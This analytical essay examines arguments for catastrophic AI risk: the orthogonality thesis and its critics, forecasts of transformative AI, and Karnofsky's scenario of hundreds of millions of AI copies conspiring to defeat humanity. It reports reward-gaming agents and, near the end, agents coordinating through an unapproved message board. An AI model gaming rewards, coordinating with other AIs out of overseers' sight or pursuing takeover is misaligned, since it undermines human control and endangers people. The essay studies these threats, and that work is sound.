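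Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the singularity claim it means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but far more of it in virtually every domain. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. The conclusion requires a single AI that is beyond our control and could have any goal, and they argue that the premises don't establish this if "intelligence" keeps either meaning throughout.

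The first test is to use general intelligence in both premises. Humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to find it pointless. A machine that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains should be able to do the same, so it is no longer obvious that such a machine could have just any goal.

Müller and Cannon then tried reading "intelligence" as instrumental intelligence in both premises. Programs already play chess and Go better than any person, and they aren't an existential risk, partly because a chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that it needs electricity and that people might turn it off. Müller and Cannon compare this kind of program to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders. A dangerous AI would need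 to think like a general, who has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

But such an AI might also have thoughts that the standard argument seems to rule out. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that, to be dangerous, would need thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". They ask what would prevent a program that can think this from also having thoughts such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They think any line between the two kinds of thought would be arbitrary.

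In the test's terms, this is a claim that the standard argument is gapped. The AI is superintelligent in both premises and only the kind of intelligence changes, so the gap isn't the jump from transformative AI to superintelligence. They don't accuse anyone of retreating under challenge. They admit that they may be wrong somewhere, and that a purely instrumental AI could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

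### The replies

One of the authors posted the paper on an online forum and asked for criticism. A reader objected that most people who worry about AI think a superintelligence *could* escape human control, not that it certainly would. The authors replied that they had meant "definitely", but that the argument might not need it. In the first step of the test, a critic who writes down a stronger premise than proponents hold may refute an argument that nobody makes. Correcting the premise doesn't remove the ambiguity in "intelligence".

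Several readers said that the orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that thinks about ethics but doesn't care about it. Dung likewise argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and give perfect answers about what it ought to do, yet have no motive to act on them.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström gave a reason why reflection might not change an AI's goal. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers protecting ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. All of this is reasoning about means, and Häggström concluded that instrumental intelligence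 is enough for both premises.

On the forum, the authors answered this kind of objection by saying that an AI with only instrumental intelligence would be very limited. They said an AI would need to be fairly general to threaten humanity, and an AI that general could also reflect on its goals. This doesn't answer Häggström's point that an AI could reflect on its goals and still see no reason to change them. When another reader said that they had confused final goals with the intermediate ones that people revise all the time, they acknowledged that they had no theory of goals. They wondered whether some goals must stay fixed for anyone to judge anything. If so, an AI whose fixed goal is to make paperclips would keep judging everything, including its own goals, by whether it leads to more paperclips.

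Another reader offered AIXI as a counterexample. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which would need more computing power than our universe could provide. It would be superintelligent, and its goal would never change. The reply was that AIXI can't reason about its goals, as the authors had already said in the paper. Both sides seem to be right about AIXI. It shows that great skill at reaching a goal doesn't logically require any ability to question that goal, but nobody can build AIXI, and a machine we could build might be different.

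Readers also pointed out that people can reflect on their goals and still devote their lives to very different ones, including genocide. Müller and Cannon suggested that the results of reflection wouldn't be random, but one reader replied that they might still be bad for us. Müller and Cannon themselves write that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate it. Another reader said that an AI might be too occupied with playing Go to think about ethics, and might notice its mistake only thirty million years after it had destroyed all life.

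### Finding the missing premise

The reconstructed argument lacks the premise that a superintelligence able to reflect on its goals might well keep a dangerous one. Bostrom had supplied this premise in the same article as the orthogonality thesis, arguing that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He listed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Müller and Cannon discuss the similar argument that an AI would try to preserve itself, but not this one.

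Müller and Cannon also took their two senses of "intelligence" from different works by Bostrom. The general sense comes from his 2014 book, while the passage they quote for the instrumental sense comes from his 2012 article. That article defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and it describes superintelligence in much the same way. So the standard argument has a gap as they wrote it out, but Bostrom had already closed that particular gap. The 2012 article mostly assumes that a superintelligence of this kind is a realistic prospect, which is a separate question.

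The argument for the shift may still be weak. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal becomes less likely to achieve it, but by then it no longer has that goal, so it isn't neglecting the means to anything it wants. If this is right, the paperclip AI could give up its goal of making paperclips without being irrational, but that doesn't give it a reason to do so, let alone to adopt a goal that suits us.

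Häggström conceded a larger exception. If there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who knows them will necessarily act on them, then the AI would stop making paperclips and do whatever morality requires. Häggström doubted that all three assumptions are true, and argued that the possibility lowers the risk but does not eliminate it.

Dung thinks that even this wouldn't make us safe. Philosophers who hold that moral judgements necessarily motivate usually accept that someone could understand morality in theory and be unmoved by it. They deny only that such a person sincerely judges anything to be wrong. On their view, a machine that said "killing is wrong" while killing us to make paperclips would not be making a real moral judgement, but it would still be dangerous.

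Writers also disagree about whether evidence from real minds and machines supports the orthogonality thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it completely separates intelligence from values, whereas evolution shaped what organisms learn around what they need to survive and flourish. That is a fair point about organisms, but Dung appeals to reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a reward and train a system to collect as much of it as it can. Such systems can get very good at collecting pointless rewards, and some video-game AIs have ended up moving in circles because that earned points. This supports the thesis for fairly narrow systems. Dung acknowledges that it is an open question whether developers could use just any reward to produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence.

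All of these disputes are about whether a premise is true, and they don't change the verdict because the argument states the premise. Dung also notes in a footnote that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence if it were better than us in a few strategically important domains. An argument based on that idea would assume a different capability, so a reader would have to test it separately.

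### From possible to likely

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an explicit motte-and-bailey charge about the same thesis. In the post, the motte is that almost any goal could in theory be combined with high intelligence. One bailey is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The other is that intelligence and goals are almost entirely unrelated, so AI is extremely unlikely to have goals compatible with ours. The AI's capability is the same in all three claims, but the probability of a bad goal changes.

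The distinction is sound. Bostrom's thesis was about what is logically possible. A commenter, borrowing an example from Garfinkel, pointed out that cars could in principle have any goals, but that this has almost no bearing on the goals they will actually have.

The post cites two small polls as evidence that people confuse the claims. In one, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, though an early comment had probably discouraged some of them from choosing the alternative. The author guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis misunderstood it.

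Even much better polls would show only that people misread the thesis. To show a shift, the critic needs someone who says that unfriendly AI is likely, falls back on saying that it is possible, and later returns to "likely". In the post's closest example, the author recalls expressing doubts about the level of risk and hearing several people paraphrase Bostrom's remark that intelligence and motivation are like two axes on a graph. They answered a question about likelihood with a claim about possibility, but the post doesn't report what they said next. The author doesn't think that Bostrom or Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the other main paper on the thesis, meant to mislead anyone.

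A commenter under the post thought Yudkowsky had left the same gap. Yudkowsky had listed the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the possibility of very rapid gains in capability, and concluded that unfriendly AI was a critical problem to solve. The commenter objected that this showed only that AI wouldn't *necessarily* have goals that suit us, and left open how likely it was to have such goals and how hard it would be to ensure that it did. Someone replied that in the text immediately after the quoted passage, which the commenter hadn't seen, Yudkowsky said there were further reasons why the problem might be difficult.

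## Forecasts of transformative AI used as evidence of danger

An argument that AI is likely to be dangerous, and not merely that it could be, requires probabilities. The best-known probabilities in this debate are for the arrival of transformative AI (TAI). Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated them in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors. In 2021 Karnofsky built on the report in the "most important century" series on his blog, Cold Takes.

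Bio Anchors is about dates. Karnofsky used the dates in a larger argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. AI that can automate science and technology will probably arrive this century.
2. Such AI could make science and technology advance explosively, and so lead to a radically unfamiliar world.
3. Such AI might also have goals that nobody intended, and might be able to defeat us in pursuing them.
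4. So this could be the most important century in history, and it could end in catastrophe.

Line 1 is only a forecast, and the claim of danger is entirely in line 3. The forecast is therefore evidence of danger only to someone who accepts that line 3 is true of the same kind of AI. It is hard to check whether both lines are about the same kind of AI because "transformative AI" has several definitions.

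### One term, several definitions

In the series, Karnofsky used a loose definition, AI powerful enough to bring us into "a new, qualitatively different future". His 2016 definition was tighter, requiring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra expressed that change as a growth rate. World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and 1% a year after 1850, so she estimated that the Industrial Revolution sped up growth about tenfold. By analogy, she counted software as transformative if it would speed up today's growth tenfold, assuming people used it everywhere it was profitable. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so her threshold is growth of 20–30% a year.

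An economy that grows at a rate r doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years, which gives these results:

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 times as large |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 times as large |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 times as large |

An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing 30% a year doubles in less than three.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra spoke of AI systems "capable of causing" this acceleration. Her definition is therefore about what the software could do to the economy, whereas Karnofsky's 2016 definition requires the revolution to happen. If every government banned a program on the day it was finished, it could still meet Cotra's definition without having caused a revolution.

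Karnofsky's main candidate for transformative AI is PASTA, his term for AI that automates science. It could be a single system or a collection of programs, some writing papers, others designing experiments and others managing the rest. He introduced the term partly to avoid the "unnecessary baggage" of arguments about AGI.

PASTA is an ability and transformation is an effect, so Karnofsky needed a premise to connect them. He argued that new ideas currently depend on people, whose number grows slowly. AI systems that could do researchers' work could also be copied, run at higher speeds and set to finding cheaper ways to make more of themselves. More ideas would lead to more researchers, who would have more ideas. Karnofsky thought this might set off an intelligence explosion, but his argument didn't require one. It would be enough for the systems to be as good as people at making more such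 systems.

### The forecasts

In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of something PASTA-like enough to count as transformative at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he called Cotra's Bio Anchors the forecast he found most informative. Her method treats computing power as the main bottleneck. She used estimates of how much computation a human brain performs to estimate how much it would take to train a transformative AI, then projected when somebody could afford that much. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains the method with diagrams.

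According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, Cotra modelled the probability that the computing power needed for transformative AI would be attainable in a given year. Computing power is only one requirement, so predicting when working software will exist takes further assumptions, and predicting that the software will cause a catastrophe takes still more.

Karnofsky also cited a 2017 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their answers, about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, were close to his own forecast. This is a higher capability than PASTA, but using it here is fair, because machines that can do every task can do science, so PASTA would arrive no later than they do. Inferring a date for such machines from a date for PASTA would require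 an additional premise.

The survey's main weakness is that its answers are inconsistent. The median date for machines that could do every task was about 2061. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, the median was about 2138, even though occupations consist of tasks. Karnofsky took this as a sign that the researchers surveyed hadn't thought very hard, and called the survey consistent with his forecast but potentially not very informative.

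Timelines have generally shortened since then, though the forecasts aren't all about the same event. In March 2026, Christiano wrote that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon, and that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, quoted this and agreed with it in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. He had shortened his own timeline by about a year and thought fully automated AI research was plausible in 2028.

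Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, gave a conditional forecast in July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thought that once AI can match human researchers at AI research, there is about a 50% chance that the next six to twelve months will bring at least as much progress as the previous several years. He gave about the same chance of something "godlike" within a year, but said he would still be worried if AI never learned to improve itself.

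### What other people took the numbers to mean

Some readers of Bio Anchors have replaced its subject, transformative AI, with a different one. Alexander's review, which the wiki page *Ajeya Cotra* excerpts, introduces it as a report on when "human-level AI" would arrive, although an AI could be human-level without being transformative, or vice versa. The review then gives the report's odds of "transformative AI" as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

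Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, likewise wrote that Cotra had put the median for AGI 30 years away. He cited the forecast to criticize Open Philanthropy, not to argue that AI is dangerous. He complained that the organization had relied on long timelines and low risk estimates when deciding what to fund, and had promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". On his account, people were using a forecast of transformative AI as evidence that there was plenty of time.

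A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* objected that Cotra's report used "transformative AI" in a specific and very extreme sense. The commenter thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable by that standard, and gave 2045 as their own. That is at least fifteen years after the dates Christiano was discussing, and some of the difference may come from the definition rather than from disagreement about AI.

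Another participant in the discussion linked the two subjects explicitly, taking Cotra's 2020 median for transformative AI to be 2050 and guessing that she would have said 2056 for an AI that could kill all humans and run the economy by itself. The guess may well be wrong, but readers know what to dispute because the participant specified both capabilities and the gap between them. Kokotajlo, for example, would dispute the order, since he thinks a takeover could come before economic growth speeds up. If he is right, the date when growth speeds up is a poor guide to when the danger starts.

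Cotra has also seen people retreat to a weaker claim. She told 80,000 Hours about a panel whose members expected that within five years AI would be able to do everything the best human experts can do, and that it would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When she asked some of them about the tension, they quickly backed off, asking what "AGI" really means and saying that we kind of already have it, although the moderator had defined it as something extreme. This would be a full motte-and-bailey only if they later returned to the extreme claim, and they were defending an optimistic forecast about jobs rather than an argument about catastrophe.

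### Vinding's objections

In a comment on Karnofsky's series, the philosopher Magnus Vinding objected to each of the definitions. He thought "a new, qualitatively different future" was so vague that people could argue about whether almost anything counted.

He found the comparison with the Industrial Revolution only slightly better. By his figures, the world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. The later period also included the fall of the Soviet Union and the rise of China. So even if growth stopped tomorrow, the computer age may already have had at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution, and existing software may already be transformative.

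Computers clearly don't meet Cotra's threshold. Tripling in 80 years takes growth of about 1.4% a year and growing thirtyfold in the same time takes about 4.3%, so by Vinding's own figures growth was about three times as fast, not ten times. At 30% a year, the economy would grow thirtyfold in thirteen years. If computers did count, "transformative AI will arrive" would be what Shackel calls a Troll's Truism, with one reading that is already true and another that is astonishing.

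It's also doubtful how much of the growth computers caused. Vinding cites estimates that the economy had already more than tripled by 1965, when few businesses had a computer. He acknowledges that software was only one factor among many, but notes that the same was arguably true of any single cause of the Industrial Revolution. If growth sped up tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed the same, it isn't clear whether the software would qualify as transformative.

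His main objection to Cotra's definition is that it leaves out much of what people fear. If the economy grew by only 1% a year for another 150 years, it would reach about four and a half times its present size, which is too slow to count as explosive growth. In that time, AI could still have gradually changed what society values, or permanently fixed its values and institutions, as it might in a fast-growing world. Helen Toner, a researcher in AI policy, makes a related point in a 2026 essay on the term "AGI". She understands that some of the people who have thought most about this expect that huge transformations might not show up in economic statistics, and she finds other signs more useful, such as how much energy civilisation produces.

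Vinding also pointed out that the definition of PASTA doesn't specify how much science would speed up. Automating all the human work needed to speed up science might speed it up slightly or a thousandfold. He expected the automation to be gradual. Scientists of the past might say that we have already automated the vast majority of their work, since computers do the calculations and draw the illustrations, yet growth has not exploded. Going from 90% to 99% automation could also take years, with growth continuing at a familiar rate.

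Vinding is right that automating science needn't cause an explosion, but a steady pace of automation could still cause one if the last steps came quickly. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of human work, and people's time is the only limit. If machines take over 90 of those hours, scientists can finish ten projects in the time one used to take. If machines take over 99, scientists can finish a hundred. The step from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies output by ten, as much as all the earlier automation did. If that step takes ten years, research output grows by about 26% a year, but if it takes fifty, output grows by less than 5% a year. The need for experiments and equipment would slow growth further.

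### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky agreed that "transformative AI" was quite vague, and said he wouldn't just hand the term to superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting clearly defined events. But he thought it pointed at something important, and he hadn't found a better way to do that. Bio Anchors said in a footnote that AI could be transformative without making growth behave exactly as described. Karnofsky had kept to the simple definition in the series because his discussion of PASTA showed what kind of thing he meant.

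He believed that some degree of automation would make science advance dramatically faster than ever before. He said this was neither self-evident nor "tightly proven" by the series. His stated reasons were the feedback loop between ideas and researchers, projections from economic history, and what particular technologies might do.

Vinding still doubted that the term "transformative AI" would give most readers a good idea of what Karnofsky meant, since computers might already qualify. He didn't think it was much clearer than "advanced AI" or "powerful AI". He also asked why a concept unsuitable for superforecasters was suitable for Karnofsky's own forecast. Karnofsky had described the exercise as forecasting "one number", the year in which transformative AI would arrive. Vinding thought that if nobody could say for certain whether it had arrived, Karnofsky should have said so from the outset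 and whenever he gave odds such as "more than 10% within 15 years".

Vinding is more persuasive here about the general term, since the probability that something will happen by a given date is hard to interpret if nobody can tell whether it has happened. His point is less damaging to PASTA, because people could check whether laboratories still needed human scientists, even if they disagreed about borderline cases.

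Karnofsky returned to the question of speed in his interview with 80,000 Hours, where he imagined an AI company that suddenly hires a million copies of its best few dozen researchers. Some people expect this to change little, because the company needs computer chips to run experiments and would have no more of them than before. Karnofsky replied that companies are desperate to hire such researchers even when chips are scarce, so they must think talent matters. He added that a company with far more talent than chips would also look for improvements that need less computing. He was sure progress would speed up, but gave only even odds of an explosion.

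Wiblin raised another objection with Karnofsky, that the world has many more researchers than fifty years ago, yet technological progress has, if anything, slowed. Karnofsky thinks ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and that this has roughly cancelled out the growth in the number of researchers. Galileo could learn basic physics by rolling balls down a slope, while physicists now need giant colliders. He expects AI to add enough researchers to outweigh the growing difficulty. This makes the connecting premise more plausible than it was in 2021, but a reader who accepts his forecast for PASTA can still reject the explosion.

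### Defining AI by its results

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects more broadly to defining concepts by their outcomes, as Karnofsky's definition and well-known definitions of intelligence and misalignment do. He thinks we would usually understand a concept better if we defined the process behind it. When people hypothesise that someone will build AGI, he argues, they know roughly what the key variables are. But "transformative AI" could refer to all sorts of things, and whether something counts could depend on politics, economics and society as well as on the machine.

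One reader answered that if we don't understand how intelligence works, it is better to name the outcome than to make up a story about the process. Another saw no need to choose between the two, since knowing the outcome helps people look for processes that lead to it.

Those are good answers for a foundation deciding which causes matter, but they are less useful in an argument about danger. To know whether an AI might turn against people, we need to know what it can do, how its developers trained it and whether it pursues goals, and we can't learn any of this from its effect on growth. Toner recommends naming the milestone that matters and the reason it matters. Two of her examples are fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people to supply its energy or chips.

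### What the evidence of 2026 supports

The evidence from 2026 doesn't match the motte-and-bailey charge's assumption that the economic claim is easier to defend than claims about very capable AI.

The world economy still grows by only 2–3% a year. In the United States, output per hour of work in businesses outside farming has risen by an average of about 2.1% a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate it doubles in 33 years. If Americans kept working the same hours, output per hour would have to grow roughly ten to fourteen times as fast for the country's economy to grow at Cotra's 20–30% a year.

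AI has begun to produce original mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the famous unit distance problem. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points on a flat surface. Wiblin describes the model as an ordinary language model with no special training in mathematics and no mathematical software. It listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and tried them until one worked, using a technique from a very different branch of mathematics.

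There is now strong evidence that AI can make discoveries that human experts had missed, but hardly any sign of economic growth on the scale Cotra describes. Someone who is challenged about AI's abilities and falls back on saying it will at least be transformative, in her sense, has moved to a claim with less support. The safe claim is the one from the invented debate, that AI will change the economy.

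Defenders of the forecast can reply that Cotra's definition doesn't require people to have adopted the software, and that adoption takes time. Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, thinks regulation is a very strong reason to expect a long delay, although AI could also shorten the delay by installing itself and training the staff. Karnofsky warned in 2021 that transformative AI might not feel as though it was on its way. He compared it to heating water, which doesn't bubble at 150°F but will at 212°F. These points are reasonable, and they mean slow growth doesn't refute the forecast. But anyone who accepts them has to defend the forecast with evidence about AI's abilities, and can't present the forecast as the cautious alternative to claims about those abilities.

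The mathematical result doesn't establish the bold claim either. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers and developers can train a model on its successes. By July, Wiblin had decided to take superhuman mathematics for granted and watch how AI handled messier work. One of his examples was an AI that manages a café in Stockholm. It had hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy, but it also ordered 120 eggs with no way to cook them, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Models keep improving at this sort of work too, but PASTA requires AI to do *all* the human activities needed to speed up science, and an AI that nobody could stop would need abilities that a discovery in geometry doesn't demonstrate.

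### Applying the test

Whether Karnofsky's argument works depends on how we define "transformative AI". If computers already qualify, line 3 becomes the claim that software like a word processor might have its own goals and defeat us. Cotra's definition is only slightly better, since causing fast growth doesn't give software goals.

Line 3 has some support under the PASTA reading. Karnofsky argues that developers would probably train such systems by trial and error, without knowing much about how they work inside. A system rewarded for gaining control of more electricity might start to seek electricity for its own sake, and nobody might notice until it was powerful. Systems that could do scientists' work might also be able to design weapons. Karnofsky makes a fuller, separate argument that AI without superhuman intelligence could take over. He used the PASTA reading himself, and he stated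 and defended the step from automated science to a transformed world. The verdict on the shift from effect to ability is therefore "bridged", even if a reader finds his defense of that step weak.

The forecast by itself isn't an argument about danger, so it can't have a gap between a modest premise and a frightening conclusion. The gap appears when someone quotes "50% by 2060" as a reason to expect catastrophe. Karnofsky's own numbers show how wide it is. According to a comment in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote in late 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. If those are the odds once transformative AI exists, his forecast of two thirds by 2100 puts the chance of a takeover from AI developed this century anywhere between

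2/3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07 and 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6.

Both cases use the same forecast. A later reply in the discussion, apparently from Karnofsky, lowered the top of the range to perhaps 50%, which would reduce the upper figure to about 0.33 without changing the forecast date of transformative AI.

In his exchange with Vinding, Karnofsky admitted that his term was vague, but he didn't replace his forecast with a weaker one and later return to the original. Alexander and Yudkowsky did describe Cotra's forecast as being about something else, but they were paraphrasing loosely, not retreating from a claim under challenge.

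Cotra's recent forecasts are harder to mistake for forecasts of disaster. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave separate odds for several milestones in 2026: 10% for nearly full automation of AI research, 5% for AI that outperforms top human experts, 2.5% for self-sufficient AI and 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control. Quoting her 10% as the chance of disaster would overstate her estimate by a factor of twenty, and a reader could see the mistake by checking the same list. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, so the other figures may need revising too.

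## Arguments that stop at human-level AI

Some writers argue that human-level AI could lead to catastrophe, without assuming that anyone will build AI smarter than a person. If such an argument works, the motte-and-bailey charge loses most of its force, because a speaker who retreats to the weaker claim about AI can still reach the frightening conclusion. A critic therefore has to check whether the AI in the argument stays at human level, and also whether the predicted outcome gets worse while the AI stays the same.

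### Karnofsky's population of copies

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky began with the usual story, in which an AI becomes vastly more intelligent than people and invents weapons they can't match. He expected that story to convince many readers, but he didn't think the danger depended on it. His alternative goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody builds an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task that a person working remotely could do.
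2. The computing power that trained this AI is enough to run several hundred million copies of it for a year.
3. The copies all want to overthrow humanity, and they coordinate.
4. When two populations have similar abilities, numbers and resources decide who wins.
5. So the copies could defeat all of humanity combined.

He used "defeat" to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He compared them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

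Line 3 is a supposition. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that people, "for some weird reason", keep designing AIs that conspire against them, and left the question of why AIs might do this to later posts. The conclusion is therefore about what the copies could do if they tried. He thought this was already worrying enough, because very few things on Earth could end civilisation if they tried, and anyone about to build one should have to explain why it wouldn't be dangerous.

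That last step needs more support. About one person in ten is left-handed, or some 800 million people, and they could do terrible damage if they all turned on everyone else. Nobody worries about this because left-handed people have no common cause. Karnofsky's AI copies would share the same training, so whatever went wrong with one would probably have gone wrong with the rest. This makes a shared aim much more likely than it is among left-handed people, but it gives no reason to expect that aim to be hostile. The argument still needs a separate case that AIs would seek power.

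### Rebuilding the copy count

Line 2 is the most unusual part of the argument, and readers can check it because Karnofsky gave his figures in a footnote. He assumed that training the AI would take 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first by the second gives the total running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

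10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.

A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work by one copy, or one year of work by 300 million copies. Karnofsky pointed out that 300 million is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. It is also about 6% of the world's working-age population.

He adapted both inputs from Cotra's Bio Anchors report. The computing needed to run the AI is a tenth of the report's central estimate. The computing needed to train it is ten times the report's central estimate of how much would be available in 2036, the year his story is set. He chose an early date to make the scenario easier to imagine, and said that a later one would only make the numbers larger.

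Real training runs have turned out to be much smaller. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about Kaplan's announcement, that figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. A reply to the post noted that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

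If an AI of human ability took 10^26 operations to train and still needed 10^14 a second to run, the same division would give 10^12 seconds of running time, enough to run about 30,000 copies for a year. The table also shows the result using Bio Anchors' central estimate of the computing power needed to run it, 10^15 operations a second.

| Operations to train | Operations a second to run | Copies for one year |
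|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | about 300 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | about 30 million |
| 10^26 | 10^14 | about 30,000 |
| 10^26 | 10^15 | about 3,000 |

Thirty thousand skilled workers could staff a large company, but they could not defeat humanity. The calculation leaves out a lot, though, so it doesn't show that Karnofsky was wrong by a factor of ten thousand.

First, the computers still exist after the training run. If the run took 100 days to perform 10^26 operations, they can perform about 1.2 × 10^19 a second. That is enough to run about 116,000 copies of the AI at once, for as long as the company keeps the machines on.

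The size of the training run also matters only because it suggests how many computers the developer has. Karnofsky imagined a developer who needed an enormous number of computers to train the AI and could then use them to run copies of it. A developer with just as many computers who needed only 10^26 operations for training could still run 300 million copies. Kaplan's figure lowers the number of copies only for a developer who has few computers in total, so a better calculation would start from how many computers the developer has.

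The amount of compute needed to run a model is also uncertain. The figure of 10^14 is based on Cotra's estimates for the human brain, not on measurements of a Claude model. A model that takes less compute to train may also take less to run, which would raise the count. The calculation also doesn't establish whether a model trained with 10^26 operations has human ability.

Several proposals for international agreements on AI rely on monitoring the few clusters of computers big enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN worried that many more clusters would qualify if 10^26 operations were enough. There would then be more developers, though each might have fewer copies of its model than in Karnofsky's story.

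### The memory objection

The blogger José Luis Ricón raised a different problem in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022). Karnofsky had counted operations and ignored memory. Ricón tried the calculation on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, assuming its developers had used 1,024 chips. Going by operations alone, those chips could run roughly 100,000 copies, each producing about a word a second. But one copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, and the chips could hold at most 32,768 gigabytes in total (32 each), enough for only about 90 copies.

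This is about a thousandfold reduction. If it applied to Karnofsky's AI too, 300 million copies would become 300,000. Ricón allowed that better engineering might recover a factor of 100, bringing the number to 30 million.

However, if what matters is how many separate jobs the AIs can do at once, memory reduces Karnofsky's count by much less than a thousandfold. A computer that has loaded one copy of a language model can use it for many conversations at once, which is how companies serve chatbots to large numbers of people. Each conversation needs some memory of its own, but far less than another copy of the model would.

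### From a large population to a victory

Even 300 million AIs would start out heavily outnumbered, with no bodies and no property. Karnofsky called the number "just a starting point". The AIs could earn money and rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on the computers they had. He thought each might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist or a quantitative trader, and that together they could end up with an economy at least as big as the human one.

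So line 4 depends on growth, which is the least supported part of the argument. To get from 30,000 copies to 300 million, the population must double about thirteen times. This takes just over a year at one doubling a month, but thirteen years at one doubling a year, which would give people plenty of time to notice. Karnofsky calculated the starting population but not the rate of growth. He wrote only that it was hard to say how fast the AIs could make money or invent things, and that they might well do it quickly.

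His scenario also has almost no politics in it. In 2021 a dollar bought roughly 10^17 operations, so a training run of 10^30 would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Computing gets cheaper, but governments would surely take an interest in a project anywhere near that size. The United States and China might each see the other's success as a threat to its survival. Whichever succeeded first might have only six months to two years before the other caught up, and would be tempted to use its AIs for weapons, surveillance and control of raw materials, which bring results sooner than most science. The country behind would have strong reasons to hurry and skimp on safety, or to sabotage its rival.

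This geopolitical objection applies to lines 3 and 4 of the argument. Line 3 requires the AIs to share an aim, but AIs that rival powers had trained for use against each other might not. It also isn't clear that anyone could find useful work for hundreds of millions of new workers within a year. Somebody has to divide up the tasks and check the results, and a new product still has to go through factories, trials and regulators, which would slow the growth that line 4 requires.

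However, an arms race could put AIs in charge of weapons before anyone knew whether to trust them. So the objection is a reason to think Karnofsky's particular story is less likely, but not that the world is much safer.

Karnofsky considered a related objection, that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would keep each other in check. He replied that this doesn't help if the AIs are willing to work together against us, because the outcome then depends on the total strength of AIs compared with humans. That's true, but it repeats the supposition in line 3.

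There is now some evidence about whether AIs would coordinate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had worked together through a shared message board that nobody had approved. This is a real case of unauthorised cooperation between AIs, though agents that cooperate on one task needn't share a lasting aim, let alone the aim of defeating humanity.

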